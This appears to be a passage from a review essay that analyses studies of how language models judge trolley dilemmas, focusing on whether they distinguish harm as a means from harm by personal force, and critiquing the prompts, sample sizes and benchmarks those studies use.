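| Grok 4 | Yes | No | Equivalent to murder | Neither |

Six of the eight models gave the answers most people give, allowing the switch to be pulled but not the man to be pushed. Gemini allowed both acts, and Mistral refused to choose in either case. Counting Mistral's refusals as "no" would have wrongly classified it as forbidding both acts, so Neuman and colleagues were right to record them separately.

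These are single choices, though, and a model that answers "no" once might answer "yes" in a fifth of its runs. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changed OpenAI models' answers to both dilemmas. The six models that agree are also not independent pieces of evidence. Neuman and colleagues expect the models' training text to overlap substantially, so the models may have learned the same answer from the same discussions.

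Neuman and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced the moral significance people attach to "personal force and intention". This goes further than their comparison allows, because the push combines the two features, as they note when they introduce the cases. Elsewhere they are more careful and recommend stories that change only one relevant feature.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) has much the same limits. It tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios. In one, the models had to choose between pushing a man, flipping a switch and doing nothing, and both chose to flip the switch. In a separate yes-or-no version of the footbridge case, both refused to push. The paper's table gives each refusal as 100%, but each figure is based on a single answer.

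The three-way question is also a poor substitute for the switch case. Someone who thinks both pushing and switching are permissible might still choose the switch as less unpleasant, so that choice doesn't show that a model considers pushing impermissible. That evidence has to come from the separate footbridge question. When Barabadi and colleagues compared versions of each model, ChatGPT 4 and 5 made the same moral choice 82.4% of the time, and Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 only 70.6%. Because versions differ this much, one answer from one version is weak evidence about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" in general.

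Their human comparison is more useful. Of 610 Iranian respondents to the footbridge question, 252 (41%) allowed the push, a much larger share than in the mostly English-speaking samples described earlier. A model that never allows the push would look fairly typical compared with those earlier samples but much too strict compared with the Iranian respondents.

### What the stated reasons name

The models' explanations may not settle the question, but some of them refer to harm as a means. Claude's, "Person used as instrument", is the clearest in the table, and it doesn't mention muscles or contact. Both models in the study by Barabadi and colleagues also cited the principle of not using people as a means to an end.

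The other summaries are harder to classify. "Intentional killing" suggests the doctrine of double effect, but a model could have learned from people to call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it. "Direct" is even harder to classify, because it could refer to the agent's use of their hands, to the short chain of events between the act and the death, or to the agent acting on the man instead of the trolley. GPT-5's "direct intentional killing" might therefore refer to both harm as a means and personal force, or to only one of them.

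Llama's reason doesn't explain why it allowed throwing the lever but rejected the push, because sending a trolley into someone is also a way of actively killing him. Grok's "equivalent to murder" restates the verdict in stronger language. Of the six models that rejected the push, only Claude gave a reason that clearly picks out one of the distinctions, at least as Neuman and colleagues summarised it.

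No summary of the models' reasons clearly names personal force. This is odd if the models are copying ordinary people, because the respondents of Cushman and colleagues cited physical contact more readily than harm as a means. The models' reasons sound more like those of philosophers. But the summaries are short and may have left personal force out, since Neuman and colleagues describe Claude elsewhere as especially attentive to it. Studies that use models' reasons as evidence should publish them in full.

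Even a complete and clear explanation wouldn't prove which feature produced the verdict. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, by predicting text that fits what came before. After a "no" to the footbridge case, a sentence about using people as instruments fits well because philosophers have often written it. It would fit just as well if the phrase "push him" had produced the "no". Neuman and colleagues accept this, and treat the reasons as describing the generated text rather than a hidden cause.

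Park and colleagues happened to record something similar in GPT-3.5. The order of the options decided whether the model called itself conservative or liberal. In the same runs, the model then rated how relevant various concerns are to right and wrong. When it had chosen "liberal", it gave slightly more weight to harm (an average of 4.02, compared with 3.84) and slightly less to purity (2.88, compared with 3.07). These shifts are small, but they go in the direction the label would suggest. Park and colleagues call this "arguably" a case of post-hoc rationalisation, which seems about right.

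Newer evidence suggests that verdicts and reasons can change separately. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered with and without its "thinking mode", which makes it generate intermediate reasoning before it replies. Each time, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose the ethical framework behind it from a list of six that included utilitarian and deontological (based on duties and rules).

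Thinking mode changed the framework more often than the verdict in all five models. The framework changed in 9% of scenarios and the verdict in 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 11% and 6% for GPT-5.5. If a model can keep its verdict while replacing the principle that supposedly supports it, the principle is doubtful evidence of how the model reached the verdict.

This finding needs some discounting, partly because a choice among six labels has more room to change than a choice between yes and no. Madur also collected three answers to each question in each mode, and the framework varied among those three in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and the mode. Some of the apparent effect of thinking is probably this ordinary variation. The variation also weakens the labels as explanations, because the same prompt can produce different ones.

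A model's stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If Claude rejects the push because it uses the man as a means, it should also object when a machine drops him in front of the trolley. If it doesn't object in the machine case, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. That second verdict would show that using the man as a means isn't enough to make Claude object, even if Claude had given no reason.

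### Explanations that fit the same gap

If a model allows the switch in 95% of runs and the push in 5%, an objection to harm as a means, to personal force, or to both could explain the whole 90-point gap. A larger gap wouldn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

The model could also be repeating what people usually say about these two cases. Neuman and colleagues found that their eight models readily recognised the classic dilemmas and described the debate about them before choosing. They worry that such familiar cases may prompt stock summaries. A model that had memorised "switch yes, footbridge no" would pass this test without responding to means or force.

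Most people allow the switch, but GPT-3.5 forbade it in 64% of its runs, so it was not just repeating the majority answer to each story. Those runs would fit better with a general reluctance to approve of killing that the switch case sometimes overcame. Such a reluctance would also fit Delphi's long list of refusals. Gemini departed from the majority answer in the other direction, by allowing the push.

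But these exceptions don't rule out recall, because the utilitarian answer to the footbridge case is also famous and Gemini may have been repeating it. A model could also reproduce the standard footbridge verdict from memory and still judge harm as a means, or harm by personal force, as worse in a story absent from its training data.

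## Adding the loop and the remote push to tell means from force

If a model allows the switch but forbids the push, the next test should use cases that have either harm as a means or personal force, but not both. In the loop case and the remote push, the harm is a means but involves no personal force, while in the collision case it involves personal force but is not a means. Possible explanations for the different judgments of the switch and the push make different predictions about these three cases.

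### Predicted verdicts

The table gives the predictions for four simplified respondents, all of whom allow the switch.

| Respondent is sensitive to | Switch | Collision | Loop | Remote push | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | Allow | Allow | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Force only | Allow | Forbid | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| Force only when the harm is a means | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
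| Neither | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

For percentages or ratings, "forbid" means clearly lower approval than for the switch. A respondent who gives no weight to either feature could also forbid all five acts, as a strict opponent of killing would. Five identical answers indicate such a respondent.

The first three respondents answer the switch and footbridge cases identically. Adding the loop or the remote push distinguishes the respondent who objects to harm as a means. The other two still give the same answers as each other, because neither objects when nobody pushes, and only the collision case separates them.

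A study that uses just the switch, loop and footbridge cases therefore can't show whether force would count against an act that harms someone only as a side effect. In the notation introduced earlier, the drop from loop to footbridge is F + I, plus the effect of whatever else differs between the stories.

### Mixed patterns

Few respondents will match a row exactly. People come closest to the third row, because personal force lowers their ratings mainly when the victim is a means, but some experiments also find a smaller drop when the victim is a means and no personal force is used. A model that responded this way would approve slightly less of the loop and the remote push than of the switch, and much less of the footbridge. The size of each drop is therefore worth reporting as well as its direction.

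The loop and the remote push should get similar answers if only means and force matter. If a model accepts the loop and rejects the remote push, harm as a means can't fully explain its answers. The model may be responding to whether the agent moves the trolley or the victim, as Waldmann and Dieterich proposed for people. Its answers would also fit Kamm's view of the loop.

The opposite pattern, rejecting the loop and accepting the trapdoor, is harder to explain, and the wording is the first thing to check. Loop stories need several sentences to describe the track, and a model that misreads where the track leads may treat the death as pointless. A simple way to test for this is to ask the model whether the five would survive if nobody were on the side track.

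Answers at the extremes can also hide an effect. If a model forbids the remote push in every run, the footbridge can't score any lower, and force will seem to make no difference. A researcher could use a rating scale and also raise the number of people saved in every case until the model approves of the remote push at least sometimes.

Finally, a model may approve of the loop *more* than the switch, and this does happen in practice. None of the four respondents would do that, so something else in the prompts must outweigh the victim's role.

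### Three small models on the loop

In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) gave the switch, loop and footbridge cases to three small open models: LLaMA 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B (called Mistral in the paper) and Qwen2.5 7B. Each prompt told the model to adopt the identity of someone of a given age, nationality and gender, "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". Combining 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders produced 852 personas. Each nationality was prompted in its own language, with translations by native speakers. The model had to reason in character and finish with a decision, and another language model then classified the reply as intervening or not.

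Hatemo and colleagues took their human figures from the "Classic Trolley" answers on the Moral Machine website, where about 68,000 people responded to each of the three trolley cases. The paper attributes the figures to the Moral Machine experiment, which is best known for a different set of dilemmas, about self-driving cars. The "Classic Trolley" answers are very probably the same ones used in the 70,000-person study by Awad and colleagues described earlier. The comparison uses people from six countries who answered all three cases in the national language, from 1,492 in Spain to 13,056 in the United States. Over two thirds were men, and most were young.

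The paper reports each model's result as a gap from the human rate. Adding the gap to the human rate gives the percentages below, which show how often people and models intervened in the switch, loop and footbridge cases, in that order. The last row is the simple average of the six rows above it.

| Persona | People | Mistral | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 86 / 79 / 55 | 95 / 96 / 61 | 93 / 99 / 59 | 80 / 91 / 27 |
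| Brazilian | 84 / 73 / 54 | 91 / 91 / 91 | 97 / 76 / 50 | 21 / 84 / 28 |
| French | 91 / 81 / 46 | 64 / 75 / 29 | 100 / 82 / 81 | 20 / 63 / 17 |
| German | 85 / 78 / 46 | 83 / 91 / 68 | 68 / 83 / 48 | 62 / 80 / 67 |
| Russian | 81 / 76 / 43 | 98 / 95 / 74 | 92 / 93 / 57 | 69 / 84 / 47 |
| Spanish | 86 / 80 / 46 | 80 / 87 / 78 | 85 / 73 / 35 | 31 / 63 / 27 |
| Average | 86 / 78 / 48 | 85 / 89 / 67 | 89 / 84 / 55 | 47 / 78 / 36 |

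People in all six countries follow the usual order of switch, loop and footbridge. But 48% chose to push, while only 11% of Hauser and colleagues' respondents approved of pushing, so a model close to these participants would look very permissive next to that earlier sample.

Mistral shows no sign of judging harm as a means more harshly when nobody pushes. It intervenes slightly more often in the loop than in the switch case for five of the six nationalities. Its lower average on the footbridge fits an aversion to force, but without the collision case we can't tell whether force lowers its intervention rate generally or only when the victim is a means. With Brazilian personas, it intervenes about 91% of the time in all three cases, the pattern expected of a respondent sensitive to neither feature.

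LLaMA's averages look most like human results, with a small drop for the loop and a much larger one for the footbridge. But the change from switch to loop varies by persona, with LLaMA's rate falling by 11 to 21 points for Brazilian, French and Spanish personas and rising by 1 to 16 points for American, German and Russian ones. A stable objection to harm as a means would not reverse when the persona and language change, so LLaMA's loop answers don't show whether it judges such harm to be worse.

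Qwen is the outlier. It intervenes more often in the loop case than in the switch case for every nationality, and its average rises from 47% to 78%. This more likely reflects something in the switch prompts that discouraged intervention than a preference for killing someone as a means over killing someone as a side effect. The rise is 62 points in Portuguese, 43 in French and 31 in Spanish, but only 11 to 18 in English, Russian and German, which suggests a problem with the translations or with Qwen's command of some languages.

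Qwen's results also show that the two-case test can mislead. Its average gap between switch and footbridge is only 12 points, and with Brazilian and German personas it pushes the man more often than it pulls the lever. The gap between loop and footbridge is 42 points.

All three models intervene less on the footbridge than in the loop for every nationality, although in two of the 18 comparisons the difference is no more than 0.2 points. A respondent who cared only about means would treat these two cases alike, so harm as a means can't be the whole reason the models reject the push. The difference could come from the muscular force, or from moving the man instead of the trolley. The remote push would help to separate these explanations, but the study did not include it. It also left out the loop weight case, which is the proper comparison for the loop.

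In addition, nationality and language always change together, so we can't tell which of them moved the answers. If each persona answered once, each percentage for a model is based on 142 replies, and differences of up to about eight points could easily be chance. The paper prints the footbridge story as its French switch prompt. This is probably a mistake in the paper rather than in the experiment, because Mistral and LLaMA answered the two French cases quite differently. A model playing a stereotyped Spaniard is predicting what such a person would do, which may differ from its own judgment of what is permissible.

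### Variants that change neither feature

Many studies give models a long list of trolley variants, but most of the variants change who or what is on the track, not how the harm comes about. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) put 27 dilemmas from a set called Absurd Trolley Problems to 14 models under ten moral framings, such as utilitarianism and family loyalty, and collected 3,780 decisions. Pulling the lever kills your mother in one dilemma and destroys the Mona Lisa in another. In *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025), the side track holds a child, a scientist close to a cure for cancer, or a USB drive.

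Experiments like these can show how a model values different people and things. They don't test whether it judges harm as a means, or harm by personal force, as worse, because the agent always pulls a lever and the victim always plays the same part in the plan. A few dozen answers to the remote push would be more informative here than the 3,780 decisions Ding and colleagues collected.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) came closer by varying the method of diverting the trolley. It tested the same model that Hatemo and colleagues call LLaMA. Its 15 versions of the dilemma each used a different method and kept the five people and the one person anonymous.

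| Kind of method | Methods | Replies recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Lever, crowbar on the rail, concrete barrier | 2 of 3 |
| Technological | Electric button, laser sensor, software command | 1 of 3 |
| Psychological | Lying to the conductor, bribing a bystander, hypnotic trigger | 3 of 3 |
| Indirect | Siren, signal lights, demolition charge | 2 of 3 |
| Institutional | Military order, authorization code, medical protocol | 3 of 3 |

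None of the 15 methods applies bodily force to the victim. The closest are levering at a rail with a crowbar and pushing a concrete barrier onto the track, but in both the agent applies force only to the equipment, and the trolley kills the victim. The victim's death is also a side effect in every method, since each one only redirects the trolley. All 15 versions therefore belong in the same cell as the switch case, and none of the four respondents in the table of predictions would have a reason to judge them differently. Some methods do introduce other moral problems, such as deception and bribery.

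Eleven replies recommended intervening, none recommended holding back, and four discussed the arguments without choosing. Those four include the replies to the ordinary lever and electric button cases. The model did clearly recommend intervening when that meant lying to the conductor or paying a bystander $10,000 to pull the lever for the agent.

One reply per prompt is too little to show that Llama is more comfortable with bribery than with levers. Dasdan and colleagues kept single replies, at a temperature of 0.5, because the service they used was too unstable for repeated runs. A model that avoided choosing in 30% of its runs, whatever the method, would typically produce four or five non-answers among 15 replies. The total is a little more informative than the individual replies. None of the 15 recommended against intervening, and the chance of that would be below 5% if the model did so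 in more than about 18% of runs overall.

The wording probably contributed to the non-answers too. In the study by Hatemo and colleagues, the same model chose to pull the lever for 93% of American personas, but those prompts told it to answer in character and state a decision.

The audit also included the footbridge case, but Dasdan and colleagues coded verdicts only for the trolley variants with a diversion. For the footbridge they report internal activity, measured with Transluce, a platform that describes in words what individual neurons in a model respond to. Neurons with ethics-related labels made up 5.19% of those counted for each prompt, lever and footbridge, and the largest groups of neurons covered similar subjects. This is weak evidence that the model treats the two acts alike, because the labels are generated automatically and the study did not test whether any of these neurons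 affect the verdict.

### Why "personal" harm is too broad

Some studies include pushing but group it with other things. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, sorted dilemmas into personal and impersonal ones and gave them to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. Each model rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a group of two or three copies of itself. The copies discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to reach a consensus, and then each gave a private rating.

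Discussion made the models more accepting of personal harm. In a regression for ordered ratings, the coefficient was 0.594 (standard error 0.051), so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups (e^0.594 ≈ 1.8). Ratings of impersonal harm did not change significantly.

The coefficient measures the effect of discussion, not how much worse the models rated personal harm than impersonal harm when they answered alone. That difference would be more relevant to the question of personal force. Ratings for personal harm also had more room to rise if they started lower.

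The categories are a bigger obstacle. Keshmirian and colleagues define personal dilemmas by direct, emotionally charged harm, such as pushing one person to save five, and impersonal dilemmas by indirect or mechanical harm, such as flipping a switch. These examples are the footbridge and switch cases, so "personal" combines muscular force with contact, harm as a means, acting on the victim and probably a more upsetting description. A difference between the two categories is therefore no easier to interpret than the original gap.

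Some emotionally charged dilemmas don't involve force. In the one discussion that the paper prints at length, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one of them over. The paper doesn't mark this dilemma as personal or impersonal. It should count as personal if the test is emotion, but not if the test is the kind of force involved. The discussion also shows the group effect. The first copy rated the parent's choice 2 and the second rated it 3, but after a few exchanges in which they expressed appreciation for each other, both rated it 5.

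If a model rates personal harm lower to begin with, discussion will narrow the gap between the push and the switch. The difference could therefore be smaller when models discuss the cases than when each is questioned alone, so the two results should not be treated as measures of the same thing.

### The missing cases

A non-exhaustive search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that give a language model the remote push, the pole or the collision case. This is a serious gap, because the ordinary footbridge case can't separate the effect of muscular force from that of touching the man or moving him instead of the trolley.

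The nearest substitute is *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It uses 23 dilemmas with eight versions of each, one for each combination of whether the agent uses personal force, whether the harm is a means, and whether the agent benefits. Some versions therefore have personal force or harm as a means without the other, as the collision case and the remote push do. The models were given the dilemmas as text or as pictures with the text embedded, and answered only yes or no, at a temperature of 0.

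With text alone, LLaMA 3.2 90B was less willing to act when the harm was a means. The effect was −0.42 on the log-odds scale, which cuts the odds of acting by about a third. If the model would otherwise act half the time, it would act about 40% of the time. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant effect in text. With pictures, LLaMA's effect shrank to nearly zero (+0.06), and GPT-4o-mini became slightly more willing to act when the harm was a means (+0.15).

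LLaMA's text result is probably the best evidence here that a model can judge harm as a means to be worse across a range of stories. But it doesn't apply directly to the trolley cases, because the 23 dilemmas also cover conflicts over fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the comparison balances the numbers on the two sides instead of setting five lives against one. GPT-4.1-mini also rewrote the descriptions for fluency, which could introduce small differences between versions that should be matched.

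The study is less helpful on personal force than its design suggests, because the main text reports effects for harm as a means and for self-benefit but none for personal force or the interaction. Yang and colleagues also define personal force partly as direct physical contact, so a push with a pole would not fit clearly into their categories.

Adding Greene and colleagues' four footbridge versions and their collision case would fill most of the gap and take five prompts per model. These stories are probably much rarer in training text than the switch and ordinary footbridge cases, so a model would be less able to answer them from memory.

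## Rewriting the dilemmas without trolleys

A language model may give the usual verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases from memory, especially if the prompt names the trolley problem without describing it. A new story with the same causal structure could prevent this, but is hard to write. Some published rewrites keep the familiar wording, and others change the causal structure.

### Remembering a verdict or applying a rule

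Test prompts can be very close to famous texts. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models a version of the switch case in Thomson's own words, including her joke that "Mrs. Foot has arranged" for a workman to be on the side track. Thomson's article also gives her opinion of the case, so any model trained on the article was trained on that opinion too.

Fixed sets of test questions carry the same risk, even when the questions are less famous. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 kept the same test cases throughout the evaluation, and 37 relied on artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems. Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on widely available test sets, and welcome methods that generate new dilemmas for each test.

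Rewriting the dilemmas can't remove every influence of human writing, and it doesn't need to. Neuman and colleagues point out that models have no bodily aversion to pushing. They interpret the difference between models' judgments of the lever and footbridge cases as a learned representation of how human cultures describe personal force, which safety training may have strengthened. That could mean either that a model memorized the verdict on one story about a man on a bridge, or that it learned a general tendency to object when someone shoves a person to their death.

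Only the second would count as judging harm by personal force to be worse. The tendency must show up in a story the model has never seen. It still counts if the model learned it from text, since people also learn much of their morality from others.

### When a few words change the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue that language models generalise to text with similar wording, but are not guaranteed to generalise to text with similar meaning. On this view, a model's verdict on the footbridge dilemma might not carry over to a story about a flooded tunnel, even if the two have very similar structures.

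Their experiment tested the argument by slightly rewording 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier studies so that their meaning changed. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, "shame" became "shave". After exclusions, 374 Americans rated either the original or the altered items, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models saw some examples with ratings, then rated both sets ten times. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

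| Respondent | Average change in rating after rewording | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The models' ratings matched people's almost perfectly on the original items, but the models often rated the altered items as if nothing had changed. People rated the beard cutter −2.94 in the original version and 0.48 in the altered one, while GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. GPT-4o-mini also gave 3.74 to someone who finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its key, slightly more than it gave to someone who looks for its owner.

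These results probably exaggerate the problem for current models. All four models tested are now old, and the two based on Llama responded to the changes noticeably more than the two from OpenAI. Some of the altered items are also absurd, such as one in which a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed widely about how to rate them.

Still, the experiment shows a weakness of matched pairs, which also differ by only a few words. A model that judges the loop and loop weight cases alike may have missed the sentence about the weight.

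### Medical versions

Hospitals are a natural setting for the dilemmas because doctors make decisions that save some people and harm others. In *Ethical Alignment of LLMs in Healthcare*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave 13 models five medical dilemmas, ten times each, and required a yes or no answer. They classed each yes as utilitarian and each no as deontological.

The paper does not sort the dilemmas by causal structure, but Thomson's vanishing test provides a way to do so. The table adds up the answers the paper lists for each model, so each row covers 130 replies.

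| Proposed act | Victim's role by the vanishing test | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an unwilling man's foot to make an antidote for 12 people | Means | 23 (18%) |
| Kill a healthy person and give the organs to five patients | Means | 2 (2%) |
| Require a vaccine that protects many children but makes some seriously ill | Side effect | 118 (91%) |
| Move a dying patient out of intensive care, against his will, to free the bed for a young scientist | Side effect | 19 (15%) |
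| Give a dose of morphine that relieves a dying patient's pain and ends their life | Side effect | 78 (60%) |

Both acts that involve harm as a means got few approvals, but this may not show that the models object to harm as a means. The intensive care case got even fewer approvals than the foot case, although its plan needs only the bed and would go more smoothly if the patient had already left. An objection to overriding someone's refusal would explain those two results about as well, but it doesn't explain everything, because the vaccination is mandatory too.

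The five stories differ in too many ways for this comparison to work. The man in the park loses a foot, the organ donor dies, and the morphine patient is both the person harmed and the person helped. The questions also differ. One is "Will you cut the foot?" and another is whether it would be ethical to kill the donor. The medical versions include both causal structures, but no two of them form a matched pair.

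In the foot case, the agent presses a button that operates a laser knife. As in the remote push, the man is harmed as a means, but nobody uses muscular force on him. Llama 3.1 8B approved in all ten runs and Qwen-2-7B in nine, accounting for 19 of the 23 approvals. To find out whether these two models give no weight to harm as a means, a researcher would need to pair this case with one in which the man loses his foot as a side effect of saving the same 12 people.

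Nor do the medical settings get rid of familiar wording. The foot case comes from the philosopher Peter Unger and the transplant case from Thomson, and Sorin and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably met similar scenarios in training. Recall could easily explain the near-unanimous verdict on the transplant, which is about as famous as the footbridge. (The paper calls that verdict unanimous, but its own results show Qwen-2-7B approving twice.)

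A revised version of the study, *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas* (2025), added a fourteenth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and reports shares of utilitarian answers from 20% to 80%. These totals are weak evidence about either distinction. GPT-4 scored 20% in the first version because it accepted the vaccination every time and rejected everything else.

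The revision also raises the question of whether approving the morphine reflects the doctrine of double effect or an endorsement of euthanasia, and notes that an AI's "intent" remains undefined. But the physician's intention is the one that matters in a test of moral judgment. The prompt describes a physician who wants to relieve pain, which makes the death a side effect. The case lacks a counterpart in which the physician relieves the pain *by* killing the patient.

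Safety training may also cause the refusals. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark that includes medical scenarios, gave models explicit rankings of moral priorities to follow. The models generally responded to these instructions, but much less when following them required direct harm. Even when the ranking called for killing one healthy patient to save five, models let the five die. The paper attributes this to safety training, which it says has taught models to avoid outputs associated with harm even when instructions call for them.

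Without a ranking, nine of the ten models behaved most like one that puts avoiding "direct personal harm" ahead of reducing total harm. This is similar to the human preference, but "direct personal harm" again combines whether a victim is used with how they are harmed. *CORDA* treats the result as a profile of behaviour and doesn't claim to have found a hierarchy of values inside the models.

### An airport in place of a track

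Schelb and colleagues wanted to know how far models' answers depend on having seen the trolley problem in training. They used Thomson's text, which asks whether turning the trolley is permissible, and a version that asks the model to choose between turning it and doing nothing. They then rewrote the choice as one faced by an air traffic controller. A light aircraft carrying only its pilot has permission for an emergency landing on the only runway. A plane carrying five people then also asks to make an emergency landing, and whichever aircraft doesn't land will crash.

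The rewrite keeps part of the trolley dilemma's structure. The pilot's death is a side effect, because the five could land safely if the light aircraft vanished, and the controller uses no personal force. But the workman on the side track is safe until the driver turns the trolley towards him, whereas the pilot is already in danger and has been counting on the runway. The controller withdraws a rescue instead of redirecting a threat. Schelb and colleagues call the two stories equivalent, which seems too strong.

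Here are the results for seven of the 15 models. Each model gave 750 replies, answering as survey participants with various surnames, so each percentage should represent 250 replies.

| Model | Calls turning the trolley permissible | Turns the trolley | Gives the runway to the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
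| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Aya-23 35B | 2.8% | 30.4% | 100% |

The last two columns can be compared because the models were asked to choose in both. Moving the dilemma from the track to the airport changed the rate of intervention by more than 20 percentage points in five of the 15 models. The rate fell by 54 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and rose by 70 for Aya-23. Schelb and colleagues take such changes as a sign of inconsistency, but some of the changes could be reasonable responses to the differences between the stories.

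The airport version gives an idea of how much a change of setting can matter, but it can't show whether a model draws either distinction, because it has no footbridge counterpart. If a researcher set the means version in a hospital and the side-effect version at an airport, the difference in setting could easily hide an effect as small as the 16-point gap between people's judgments of loop and loop weight. The two versions need to share a setting, and the test needs to repeat the pair in several settings.

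### Stories built from a causal diagram

OffTheRails, the benchmark that Fränken and colleagues built from their two causal diagrams, is the most systematic attempt to write the dilemmas without trolleys. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models tested on it date from 2023, but it is still the clearest example of the method.

The method begins with a template containing blanks for an agent, an action, a harm, a good result and other possible causes of the harm. GPT-4 filled in the blanks, and a program joined the pieces into short stories. Each scenario came in eight versions, which combined three features:

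- The harm is a means to the good result or a side effect of it.
- The harm is evitable, so it happens only if the agent lets it, or something else would cause it anyway.
- The agent brings the harm about by acting, or fails to stop someone else from doing so.

With 50 scenarios, this made 400 test items. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which will temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In the inevitable version, city-mandated construction would close the park anyway. In the omission version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't prevent it.

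Fränken and colleagues tested ten of the scenarios. They first asked 80 people to rate how good or bad the results in each scenario were, from 1 to 7, to check that the harms and benefits were balanced. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones, as intended. Ratings showed no credible difference between the means and side-effect versions, so neither set of scenarios contained worse harms.

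The main experiment used only the mild harms, because earlier work suggested that severe ones could mask the other effects. A hundred people each judged 16 of the 80 items, so each item received 20 ratings. They rated how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm.

| Comparison | Difference in permissibility (95% interval) | Difference in intention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
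| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Action minus omission | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People therefore rated the act as slightly less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means. The paper's running text specifies the seven-point scale only for the first experiment, but the 0.09-point difference in permissibility would be small on either a seven-point scale (1.5% of the distance between its ends) or a five-point one (a little over 2%).

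Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of action on permissibility. But the estimate in the last row of the table is 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.09 for means, and both intervals exclude zero. The effect of action goes against their prediction, since people rated acting as slightly *more* permissible than failing to prevent the harm. If that effect is too small to count as a finding, the slightly larger effect of means is not much of a finding either.

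Like people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. The published contrasts cover only people, so the model results show only the direction of these differences, and results from an earlier benchmark called MoCa conflict with them. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63. Their intention ratings correlated at only 0.30, partly because the models often refused the intention question by giving a neutral answer, or chose the lowest rating available.

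### How much OffTheRails shows

The park story fails the vanishing test. If all the residents were away, nobody would miss the park, and Noor could still renovate it. She needs the park to be closed, but she doesn't need anyone to be deprived or disappointed. This harm is a side effect by the definition used for the trolley cases, although Fränken and colleagues present the story as a case of harm as a means.

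The harm looks like a means because the story introduces it with "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities", which labels it a means whatever the plot implies. A model could have learned from moral philosophy that "as a means" tends to precede disapproval, and it would then rate these items lower without working out what the plan needs. People could respond to the phrase too. Rerunning the items without it would be an easy way to test for this effect, although in stories like Noor's there may then be no distinction left to detect.

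One faulty example doesn't prove that all ten scenarios have the same fault. But Fränken and colleagues report that GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions together. They had it write each version in a separate request, with human supervision at that stage. This probably improved each version, but the two can differ in incidental details, so they aren't strictly matched.

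GPT-4 also judged stories it had written. It may have interpreted its own phrasing more easily, or reproduced associations it had put in the stories. This is less worrying because Claude 2.1, which wrote none of the stories, showed a similar pattern.

Because the harms are mild, the result is limited as evidence about trolley problems. A model might well distinguish means from side effects when the harm is a closed park, but refuse all killing alike. The distinction could also be stronger in trolley problems. Fränken and colleagues suggest that their effects were weak partly because readers could imagine someone else stepping in to do the same thing, which trolley stories rule out.

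OffTheRails didn't vary personal force, so it offers no evidence on whether models judge harm by personal force as worse. It found that two models from 2023 rated acts lower when a story presented a mild harm as a means, but this is far from showing that the models had inferred the victim's role from the plot.

### Controlled rewrites on newer models

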